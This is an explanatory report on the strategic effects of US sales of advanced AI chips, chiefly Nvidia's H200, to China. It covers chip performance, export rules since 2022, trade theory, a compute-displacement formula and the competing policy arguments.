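# Strategic consequences of selling advanced AI chips to a rival state

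## The chips, the buyers and the US rules since 2022

AI chips perform enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the computation needed to build and run a modern AI model. American companies design the best ones, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China to limit what Chinese companies can do with frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), for both military and civilian purposes. It has tightened and loosened the restrictions since then. In December 2025 President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a strong chip but no longer the top of the line, to approved Chinese customers. By the autumn of 2026 Nvidia had sold some and then stopped.

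If Washington licensed several hundred thousand of these chips for China, they could supply a machine in the class of Colossus, the computing fleet of Elon Musk's company xAI, as it stood in mid-2025. A single Chinese company would need to get all the chips and have the power and buildings to run them. In June 2025 Colossus held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 chips of the newer Blackwell generation, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. At the chip speeds given in the analysis, that fleet is equivalent to about 276,000 H200s.

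People in the field call this kind of capacity compute, meaning the number of chips weighted by their performance. Counting the compute sold is easier than estimating how much a sale adds, because Chinese companies might have got some of the same compute anyway, from the domestic chipmaker Huawei, from smugglers or by renting foreign data centres. The effects of a sale to China may also be quite different from those of a routine sale between two private firms, because some Chinese buyers acquire chips illicitly, foreign firms come under pressure to hand over technology, and the state subsidises its own chipmakers and intervenes in what its companies may buy.

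### What an AI chip does

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs text through it, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over a vast body of text for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model. When a user types a question, the chips calculate the answer one word fragment (a "token") at a time. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model.

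No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so companies wire thousands of chips into a cluster. Each chip handles a slice of the model or the data, and the chips swap results over a fast network before taking the next step. This matters for export policy because a buyer with weaker chips can often make up the difference by buying more of them. Khan and colleagues argue that where buyers can network different chips in similar ways, performance per dollar is more informative than performance per chip. That seems right up to a point, but a larger cluster of weaker chips also needs more electricity and cabling, and spends more of its time passing data between chips.

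The chip's performance depends mostly on its processing speed and memory bandwidth. Processing speed is the number of operations it can do each second. Memory bandwidth is how fast it can move numbers from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Chinese factories have trouble making HBM in large quantities.

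A rough calculation shows why both processing speed and memory bandwidth matter. A chip exactly at the two ceilings in the US licensing rule of January 2026 would do 2,625 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and move 6,500 gigabytes a second to or from memory. The calculation assumes that this chip runs a model with 70 billion weights of one byte (8 bits) each.

- To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all the weights once. That is 70 gigabytes, and at 6,500 gigabytes a second it takes about 11 milliseconds.
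- It also has to do roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. That takes about 0.05 milliseconds.

The chip spends about 200 times longer reading the weights from memory than calculating. Operators compensate by serving many users at once, so that each pass through the weights produces a token for every user. But the chip must also keep a working record of each user's text in memory, and once the memory is full, it can't serve more users at once. Khan and colleagues give the example of Llama 2 70B, a Meta model of this size. It leaves so little spare memory on an H100 that the larger memory of the H200 doubles the output, even though both chips calculate at the same speed.

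In training, by contrast, the chip processes a great deal of text for every pass through the weights, so processing speed is usually the limit. A chip can therefore be poor for training and still good for inference. Nvidia has sold China one such chip, the H20, which belongs to the same generation as the H200 and has strong memory but a much lower processing speed. Khan and colleagues rate it as highly competitive for its price on some inference work.

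### Measuring and comparing the chips

US export rules rank chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in the calculation. The H200 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800.

Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. The H200 does about half as many operations on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts twice as much, so the TPP is the same. TPP does not count memory, which is why the H20 scores so low and why the H100 and H200 score the same. The January 2026 rule set a TPP ceiling of 21,000, about a third above the H200's score, and added a separate ceiling for memory bandwidth.

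The H100, H200 and H20 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The table compares the Hopper chips that matter most for China with two from the next generation, Blackwell: the B300, its flagship, and the B30A, a cut-down version that Nvidia hoped to sell in China. The estimates of relative power and cost follow Khan and colleagues.

| Chip | Generation | Processing power | Value for money | Sale to China |
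|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, weakened | About a sixth of an H200 | Weak for training, competitive for some inference | Licences for limited quantities since August 2025 |
| H200 | Hopper | TPP of about 15,800 | Matching a top US training cluster costs about 50% more | Case-by-case licensing since January 2026 |
| B30A | Blackwell, cut down | About half a B300 | Matching a top US training cluster costs about 20% more | Refused by Trump in November 2025 |
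| B300 | Blackwell | More than twice an H200 on 8-bit numbers | The standard of comparison | Above the January 2026 ceiling |

Khan and colleagues find that the H200 and Blackwell perform about equally per dollar for many inference workloads. Blackwell is up to five times better per dollar on the work that suits it best, and about 1.5 times better for training. Nvidia's marketing credits Blackwell with 30 times the H200's inference performance, but Khan and colleagues point out that this figure compares single chips without accounting for the H200's lower price, and assumes a very large network of Blackwells, which most workloads don't need. The comparison also runs the model in a 4-bit format on Blackwell and an 8-bit format on the H200, even though the H200 can get much of the benefit of the 4-bit format by storing the weights in 4 bits and doing the arithmetic in 8.

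This analysis is weakest in its treatment of the 4-bit format, which Blackwells support but Hoppers such as the H200 do not. Khan and colleagues used 8-bit speeds as their main yardstick because, in December 2025, no frontier company was known to train large models in a way that exploited 4-bit calculation. They expected that some might start during 2026. As more labs do, the H200 will fall further behind Blackwells, and selling it will matter less than the headline comparison implies. The paper also gives 4-bit results, which differ widely from the 8-bit ones.

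The chips' age is another complication. At the end of 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still consisted mostly of Hoppers. Khan and colleagues estimate that a generation is used to train frontier models for roughly four years on average. The H100 came out in 2022, so Hoppers would be reaching the end of that period about now. Nvidia has also sped up its releases to roughly one generation a year, which will probably shorten the period. A Chinese lab, though, has to compare the H200 with whatever else it can buy, and Huawei's published plans contained no chip to match it before the last quarter of 2027.

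### Who makes, buys and licenses them

Nvidia designs chips but has no factories. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the H200 in Taiwan and uses the same class of process for the Blackwells. The two generations also share much of the same memory and packaging capacity, so when supply is tight, an order of H200s for China can mean fewer Blackwells for other buyers. AMD is the other relevant American designer, and its MI325X falls under the same licensing terms as the H200. Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative.

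The customers are mostly China's big internet companies, which develop AI models and also run them for very many users. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Several of the large internet firms had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the months before November 2026. That is enough for a useful cluster, but one under 4% of the size of Colossus in mid-2025.

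A sale needs Beijing's approval as well as an American licence. Beijing has restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on US technology, and in early November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. The main bodies in Chinese industrial policy are the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the economic planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. China was already pursuing a domestic chip industry in 2014, when it issued a national semiconductor policy (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025), eight years before the first broad American controls on AI chips. Granting more American licences probably would not, by itself, make Beijing give up that effort.

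The main US office is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Most of its decisions about chips for China depend on how it treats licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial", an exporter may apply but should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each application and may approve it.

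### The rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The chip limits applied to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which kept the speed of calculation but slowed the links between chips. A year later BIS closed that route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the test for link speed and judged chips on their total processing performance (TPP) and their TPP relative to chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the revised limits.

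From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the receiving site was in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this requirement. On 2 December 2024, the Biden administration restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists this restriction first among eight major actions. The memory controls affect Huawei more than Nvidia's customers, because Huawei's Ascend chips are not much use for AI without fast memory.

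In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide tiered licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

US policy changed repeatedly over the rest of 2025. In April the new administration required a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped its sale. It reversed course in July and issued licences in August. In November Trump refused to allow sales of the B30A to China. News came on 8 December that the Commerce Department would allow sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell it in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The payment is a 25% tariff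 that Washington charges when the chips arrive in the United States from Taiwan for testing, before they go on to China.

The new policy became law on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing. The change applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the H200 for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, still faced a presumption of denial. It could, however, rent time on American chips in somebody else's data centre there, including chips better than the H200.

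In November 2026 Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for the H200 decision, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and the circumstances drew much closer scrutiny to how the company's chips reach China. Within about ten days, on 16 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule that extends licensing to remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network. The rule was the first policy response to the affair, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026), but surely not only that, since lawyers had expected parts of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) separates the generally anticipated changes from the surprises. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the BIS press release,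 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

On 17 November, Nvidia's Colette Kress announced on the company's earnings call that it was no longer shipping licensed Hoppers to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast, as Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Beijing's import limits and the political climate in Washington are obvious possible reasons, but both are guesses.

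The licensing policy itself seems to have survived. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, still treated a rollback of the H200 licences as one scenario among several. A few days earlier, Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, had said that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, and that the next generation would face stricter procedures, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, where senators wanted to know how Nvidia's chips might have been diverted to China, and how many. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* took up the questions that the hearing left unanswered.

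## How sales to a state-directed rival differ from ordinary trade

Most exporters never have to answer questions like those the senators asked Huang. A soybean exporter has no interest in who eats its soybeans once the customer has paid. Economists have good reasons to expect such sales to benefit both countries, and much of that reasoning also applies to chips. But China is a military rival, so its gains may harm the United States, and its government intervenes in the market where the chips are sold.

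### The ordinary case for selling

In an ordinary commercial sale, two firms choose freely whether to deal, and the buyer pays the market price and gets only the product. Suppose a chip costs Nvidia $10,000 to make, and a Chinese internet company expects to earn $40,000 with it. At a price of $25,000, each firm comes out $15,000 ahead.

"Strategic Trade Policy" (Spencer and Brander, 2008) traces the modern understanding of trade to David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. A country does best to concentrate on the goods it gives up least to produce and buy the rest, even if it could make everything more efficiently than its partners. If China puts engineers to work on AI chips, they can't also design batteries, where they might produce more.

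Selling also pays for research. Designing a chip costs the same whether the company sells ten thousand or a million, so every extra sale helps to fund the next design. How much a lost market slows research is less clear. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI regulation and competition between states, cites a 2024 CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation from the American chip controls. This finding gives the controls some support, but the study came only about two years after they began, and during an AI boom that gave many chip companies plenty of other customers.

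A buyer who can get a good chip abroad has less reason to pay for a worse one at home. A Chinese company trying to compete with Nvidia needs customers to cover its design costs and find the faults in its products, and it gains customers when the United States refuses to sell. Scarcity may also make the buyers more skilful. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a January 2025 Brookings article, which argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to get more out of limited compute.

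### What a rival gains from buying

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways trade can give a country power. Through the supply effect, imports provide goods that make the country stronger, above all in war. Through the influence effect, a country gains power over partners who would suffer more than it would if the trade stopped. When the United States sells chips to China, the supply effect favours China, while the influence effect may favour the United States.

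*Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), by Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield, argues that security affects which countries trade with each other. Trade makes a country more efficient, which frees workers and money that its government can use for arms. This is a security externality, an effect on national security that the trading firms have no reason to include in the price. The effect is welcome between allies but harmful between adversaries. In the invented example above, if each chip did more than $15,000 of damage to American security, the United States would be worse off even though both firms profited. People disagree in large part because nobody knows how to put a dollar figure on that damage.

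Gowa and Mansfield predicted more trade within alliances than across them, and they found a large effect in data covering eighty years from 1905. *Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long 2003) reports that later tests gave inconsistent results, so it is uncertain how far governments have steered trade by this logic. The externality could still be real, since a government may overlook it or tolerate it.

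International relations scholars have long disagreed about whether a state such as the United States should mind a rival such as China gaining when both sides gain. Scholars in the liberal tradition have mostly assumed that states care about their absolute gains, and realists that they care about gains relative to others. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game to show that the two camps need not assume different preferences. In the game, a state's behaviour depends on its situation, particularly on how much it would lose by fighting. If the losses are small enough that states might use force, a rival can use a relative gain to attack later, and cooperation that would have benefited both sides breaks down. Relative gains matter much less when the losses would be too great for states to use force.

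*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that scholars have treated concern for relative gains as a cause when it is an effect that needs explaining. The essay also objects to the standard classroom argument for cooperation, in which two players meet repeatedly and learn that both do better by cooperating. That argument fails if one player can eliminate the other, because then there may be no next round.

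It's hard to say which side of Powell's line the United States and China fall on. Both have nuclear weapons, which would make open war ruinous. But a state can use an advantage in AI at less risk to itself, for example in espionage or in pressure on a neighbour. The number of competing states also matters. Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) finds that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but has much less effect when there are more than two. Frontier AI is closer to the two-country case than most industries are, so the relative-gains argument applies more strongly to AI chips than to steel.

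### How much hold the seller gets

The main strategic argument for selling is Hirschman's influence effect: if China relies on American chips, it would be hurt by losing them. But the volume of trade is a poor measure of that reliance. Hirschman held that a country's dependence is determined by how well it could find substitutes, both for what it buys and for the customers it sells to. He then used trade flows as a stand-in, as did nearly everyone after him, according to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026). Chinese companies could buy a million Nvidia chips a year and depend on them very little if Huawei were able to fill the orders, or buy a few thousand and depend on them heavily if they had no substitute. By the same test, Nvidia has little to fear from losing Chinese customers as long as others are waiting for the same chips.

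*Economic Power in International Trade* also discusses a newer theory by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in which a dominant state uses its ability to hurt others more than itself to extract payments from them. The 25% that Washington collects on each H200 bound for China looks a little like such a payment, although Nvidia may bear part of it through lower profit.

A state can gain a different kind of leverage by controlling a hub that others must use. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies networks such as the financial messaging system that banks use to arrange transfers. These networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the domestic institutions to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). A state may be able to do one but not the other.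 Farrell and Newman argue that the United States had the institutions to monitor internet communications but not to shut other countries out of them.

The theory of chokepoints excludes goods with many suppliers and no network infrastructure, so it is of little use for soybeans. It fits AI chips better, because so much of their production depends on Nvidia's designs and TSMC's factories. But chips differ from financial messaging in that a bank has to go back to the network for every payment, while a chip keeps working after delivery. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares selling chips to selling generators rather than supplying electricity, since a generator's maker has no control over what the owner runs on it. The chokepoint therefore gives Washington control over future orders but very little over the chips already in Chinese data centres.

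The comparison probably goes a bit too far. Owners want software updates, and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, makes it hard to move to another company's chips. Just Security accepts that this creates some lock-in, but notes that Google and Anthropic have moved much of their own work off Nvidia without a government telling them to. A Chinese company that rents foreign chips is much more like a power company's customer, because the data centre's operator can at least see who the customer is and can switch off the service.

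### Competing with a subsidised firm

Comparative advantage assumes that companies win customers by being better or cheaper. In the early 1980s, Brander and Spencer began studying what happens when only a few large firms compete and a government backs one of them. They call such backing strategic trade policy, where "strategic" refers to how firms respond to each other, not to military matters. Their 1985 paper on export subsidies became a standard reference.

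Spencer and Brander illustrate the idea with Boeing and Airbus competing for a market outside Europe and America that has room for only one type of aircraft. A firm alone in the market earns 50, but if both enter, each loses 5. Now Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 6 if it enters. Airbus would then make 1 even against Boeing, so it enters, and Boeing, which would lose 5, stays away. Airbus collects 56, of which 6 comes from taxpayers, and Europe is 50 better off if Boeing would otherwise have taken the market. The promise has to be credible, or Boeing will ignore it. Research subsidies can work similarly, by leading the foreign firm to cut its own research. If both governments subsidise, both can end up worse off than if neither had.

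If Huawei takes the place of Airbus, the model gives reason to doubt that Chinese revenue will keep funding American research, since Beijing can subsidize Huawei to capture that revenue. The model also offers an argument for selling, because every customer Nvidia wins in China is one Huawei doesn't get, and if Nvidia left, Huawei would gain the market without having to compete for it. The analogy is imperfect in two ways. Nvidia sells to most of the world and would keep designing chips even if it lost China entirely. The disputed market is also China's own, so the government can shut a competitor out without paying any subsidy.

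### Counting what a sale adds

These theories disagree about what a sale is worth to each side, but most of them need an estimate of how much computing capacity it adds. A simple formula gives one:

**Chinese compute = domestic production + smuggled chips + rented capacity + licensed imports × (1 − displacement rate)**

The displacement rate is the share of imported chips that only replace chips the buyer would have obtained anyway. The first three terms are set at the levels they would have reached without the sale, and the displacement rate then subtracts whatever the buyer gives up because of the sale. Rented capacity is the compute Chinese companies use through remote access. The compute ratio is American compute divided by the Chinese total. Both figures can count either all installed chips or one year's additions, as long as they match.

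The numbers in the table are invented and count all installed chips. The United States has 100 units. Without a sale, China would have 5 units in the first case and 10 in the second, including 5 units of smuggled chips. The sale is for 10 units.

| | China, no smuggling | Compute ratio | China, 5 units smuggled | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Sale, nothing displaced | 15 | 6.7 | 20 | 5 |
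| Sale, half displaced | 10 | 10 | 15 | 6.7 |
| Sale, everything displaced | 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The table's case of full displacement without smuggling could only happen over several years, because a country with 5 units from other sources can't give up 10. The imports would have to replace chips that Chinese factories would have made later. Until then, China would have more compute than it would have had without the sale. Anyone who claims that exports merely displace Huawei's chips should therefore say when the displacement would be complete.

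If the sale displaces nothing, it adds 10 units in both cases, but it cuts the ratio by two-thirds without smuggling and by half with it. People can therefore cite the smuggled chips China already has either to play down a sale, because it cuts the ratio by a smaller proportion, or to play it up, because the ratio ends up lower.

The sale can also change the American total of 100 units. When factory capacity is short, chips for China may come out of American orders. If all 10 units did, the ratio in the case with no smuggling and no displacement would fall to 90 divided by 15, or 6. Over time, the revenue could help American companies design better chips and install more of them. But the United States would need 300 units, three times its original total, to restore a ratio of 20 if China had 15.

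Real figures are much harder to find. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts the actual ratio for all installed chips at roughly 10 to 1 and lists what analysts have to estimate: the existing stock, the capacity of Chinese factories, legal imports, the smuggling rate and how long chips last. The formula leaves out chip lifespan, so anyone who applies it over several years has to subtract the chips that wear out. Errors also have lasting effects. AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek's 2025 models probably relied in part on Nvidia chips that China had imported before the rules were tightened in 2023.

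The displacement rate is harder to estimate than any of these because it compares the world with one in which the sale never happened. A single rate also doesn't show which chips the imports replaced, and the effects can differ even if China ends up with the same amount of compute. If imports replace Huawei chips, Huawei loses customers and experience, whereas if they replace rented chips, Chinese companies move their work from data centres that Washington may be able to reach to ones that it can't.

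### What the four practices change

Illicit acquisition, coerced technology transfer, subsidies and state intervention in purchases each violate a condition of an ordinary commercial sale. Countries other than China use them too, as the Airbus example shows, but together they can change every term in the formula.

Illicit acquisition means getting controlled chips or technology by breaking the law, whether through smuggling, fraud or theft. Smuggled chips add directly to China's compute, while stolen designs raise its domestic production, usually some years later. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country that the licence doesn't cover, and its effect depends on where the chips end up. A chip licensed for Malaysia that ends up in Shenzhen adds to Chinese compute. One licensed for a Chinese internet company that ends up in a military laboratory leaves the total unchanged,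 so a formula that counts only total compute misses the military's access to the chip, which is what matters in that case.

Legal sales can reduce smuggling. Smuggled chips have no warranty, and the people who move them run some risk of prosecution, so a company that can buy legally has good reason to. If five licensed chips replace five smuggled ones, Chinese compute stays the same, the revenue goes to a legal seller, and Washington has a better idea of who holds the chips. But smugglers can also switch to the better chips that remain banned, in which case licensed sales displace very little smuggling.

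A government coerces technology transfer when it requires a foreign firm to hand over know-how in return for access to its market, for instance by insisting on a joint venture with a local company. The know-how eventually raises domestic production. It can also raise the displacement rate on later sales, because Chinese companies will have better domestic chips to give up when they import. Each later sale would then add less to Chinese compute, even as the total grew. A firm that sells finished chips made in Taiwan gives Beijing fewer chances to demand technology than one that builds a factory in China, and a firm with no Chinese business gives it almost none. How much technology China gains this way is an empirical question.

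Subsidies raise domestic production too, and they can keep imports from displacing it. In an unsubsidised market, good imports would take customers from Huawei, which would then make fewer chips. If the state covers Huawei's losses or guarantees its orders, Huawei can run its factories at full capacity however many chips are imported. The displacement rate then falls towards zero, and imports add to domestic output instead of replacing it. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory has much the same effect, because output then depends on how many chips Huawei can make and hardly at all on how many it could sell. However, each customer that Nvidia wins makes the subsidy more expensive for Beijing to maintain.

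The Chinese state intervenes in purchases through import quotas and orders to buy Chinese, and also through less direct measures. Just Security mentions energy-efficiency rules that discourage the use of certain American chips, and public warnings about their security. The immediate effect is to reduce licensed imports, which keeps Chinese compute below what an open market would have given. But a government that decides how many chips come in can also choose the number that serves it best. If it admits only enough to cover what Chinese producers can't supply, the imports displace almost no domestic chips, and nearly all of them add to China's total compute.

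### Offers and completed sales

Even with an American licence, a Chinese company still has to order the chips, Beijing has to let them in, and someone has to install them before they add to Chinese compute. The H200s held up in Hong Kong had American approval but were waiting for Chinese approval. Nvidia's revenue depends on when the buyer pays, so a sale can help Nvidia before it helps a Chinese lab.

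The invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose that Washington licenses 10 units, but Beijing admits only 2, and those 2 don't replace any units China would otherwise have had. China then has 7 units, and the ratio falls from 20 to about 14. Someone who looked only at the American licences would assume that all 10 units arrived and calculate a ratio of 6.7.

An American offer to sell chips may have effects even if Beijing turns it down. If the offer stands long enough, Beijing can refuse while Huawei keeps up with demand and accept when Huawei falls short, though Washington can withdraw the offer in the meantime. Chinese companies have to plan their data centres without knowing what either government will do next, and a company that trusts neither may keep ordering from Huawei even while the American offer is open.

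## The cases for selling, refusing and selling up to a limit

Nearly everyone in the American argument over these offers wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Jensen Huang repeatedly said he wanted this too while he ran Nvidia and pressed for permission to sell. People disagree about how big the lead needs to be and how much a sale would shrink it.

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale" policy, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He thought this was no longer enough for technologies that many others depend on, such as advanced logic and memory chips, where the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The first broad export controls came three weeks later. Sullivan also hoped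 that controls could wear a rival down over time. He pointed to that year's restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment.

If the aim is Sullivan's, to keep the lead as large as possible, any chip that adds to Chinese compute does some harm, and the seller has to show that the sale brings a bigger benefit elsewhere. If a lead of some fixed size is enough, the United States can sell a certain number of chips without giving up anything it needs.

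### The case for selling

Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this case and has made it at the greatest length. Officials in the Trump administration argue along similar lines, as does the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Put together, their reasoning goes like this:

1. China already has plenty of AI compute and will build more, whether or not American companies sell there.
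2. A refusal therefore mostly changes whose chips Chinese developers use.
3. Moving software from one company's chips to another's is slow and expensive, so developers who stay with Nvidia now are likely to stay later.
4. Every order Nvidia wins takes money and experience away from Huawei, which would otherwise have a huge market almost to itself.
5. The profits help to pay for Nvidia's next chips.
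6. If American companies get the newest chips first, the United States keeps its lead.

So America should sell China good chips that are no longer its best.

Huang defended most of these claims in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said China has so much electricity that its companies can make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. He also said the chips that Chinese factories can make are roughly as good as Hoppers, which had trained most of the models then in use. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* adds that Huawei is trying to compete with Nvidia on whole systems rather than individual chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 Blackwells. CloudMatrix also influenced the officials who approved the H200 sales, according to a Bloomberg report carried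 by Advisor Perspectives (2025).

This is a good argument that China could match American systems if it had enough chips, but a much weaker one that China can make enough. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "millions" and did not elaborate.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the software argument bluntly in July 2025, saying the United States should sell China enough that its "developers get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China*. The "stack" means the chips together with the software, models and applications that run on them. ITIF explains that Nvidia's CUDA supports the most popular tools for building AI models, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, natively supports a tool of Huawei's own. ITIF wants sales soon because developers who have gone to the trouble of switching to CANN may not want to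 switch back.

Huang also argued that Chinese AI models could win Huawei customers outside China. Chinese labs publish many of their models for anyone to download. If those models run best on Huawei's chips, he said, buyers in India, Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia will have a reason to choose Huawei too. He told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei's chips first.

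Huang described a precedent at a think-tank event in December 2025, recorded in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). People thought policy had confined Huawei's mobile-network business to China, he recalled, but it had a billion phone users to itself there and grew large enough to export its 5G equipment across the countries of China's Belt and Road programme. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* objects that a country with Huawei's 5G equipment has to use Huawei's 5G software, whereas AI chips run a wide range of models. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes that Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips will go on to use American models. It is a weaker objection to Huang's point about the chip market, because a protected home market could help Huawei whatever models its customers run.

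As another precedent, Patel noted that Apple and Tesla sold excellent products in China for years, yet Chinese phones and electric cars came to dominate. Huang replied that drivers can easily change brands, but people rarely abandon a computing platform once they have built on it.

Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, reports Huang's complaint that its share there had fallen to zero. Huang valued the Chinese data-centre market at $50 billion for 2025. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence expected H200 sales of only about $10 billion a year, and only if China accepted the chips, according to Advisor Perspectives. That estimate now looks good, since Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hoppers in its last reported quarter, a rate of nearly $10 billion a year. The US government also has a financial interest through its 25% charge,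 which ITIF opposes because it wants Nvidia to spend the money on research.

Officials have relied heavily on the promise to keep the best chips at home. In defending sales of the H20, Lutnick said China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who joined the administration in January 2025 as an AI adviser, was also defending them when he called the H20 "deprecated" and agreed that the United States shouldn't sell China its best chips, according to *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025). Five months later, the administration used much the same reasoning to defend selling the far more powerful H200.

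White House officials also said in December 2025 that the volume of H200s would be too low to matter in the competition for cloud customers outside the United States, according to Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global*. They hadn't announced a limit at that point. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the hope of slowing Huawei, because sales too small to help Chinese AI companies much are probably also too small to take much business from Huawei.

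Supporters of selling concede several points to their opponents. Lutnick said that China was "more than capable" of building its own chips. ITIF accepts that Beijing would rather have Chinese companies buy domestic chips, even inferior ones. It notes that Beijing banned those companies from buying Nvidia products in September 2025, a month after Washington had cleared the H20. ITIF sees the ban as proof that the American controls had been giving China exactly what it wanted. Sacks saw Beijing's reluctance as more of a problem. He said in December that selling "lagging" chips was supposed to take market share from Huawei, but he thought the Chinese government had "figured that out".

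Huang conceded the most. Patel asked him about Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Huang agreed that it would be bad if Chinese companies developed the next such model first, and proposed that American and Chinese researchers discuss what not to use AI for. He still defended sending chips, saying "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

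Patel thought Huang contradicted himself by claiming both that Nvidia would win because its chips were so much better and that China would do the same things without them. Both claims could be true if Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips because they are easier to program, but could get just as much computing done on a larger number of Huawei's. Huawei would have to be able to supply that many chips. If it can't, selling Nvidia's chips gives China more computing power, and the sale is justified only if the benefits to Nvidia outweigh the help to China.

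Nvidia may not argue as hard for selling from now on. AsiaOne reported that Colette Kress, who announced the halt in shipments, is the interim chief executive. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognises that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

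### The case for refusing

The opponents of selling start from what China lacks:

1. Chips are the one major input to AI in which China is well behind.
2. Chinese factories won't be able to make enough of them for years, so imports add to Chinese compute.
3. A company that wires enough older chips together can do frontier work with them.
4. Beijing will build up its own chip industry as fast as it can in any case, so sales won't keep China dependent for long.
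5. While chips are scarce, every one that goes to China is one that an American buyer doesn't get.

If all this is right, the United States is selling its main advantage for a modest amount of revenue.

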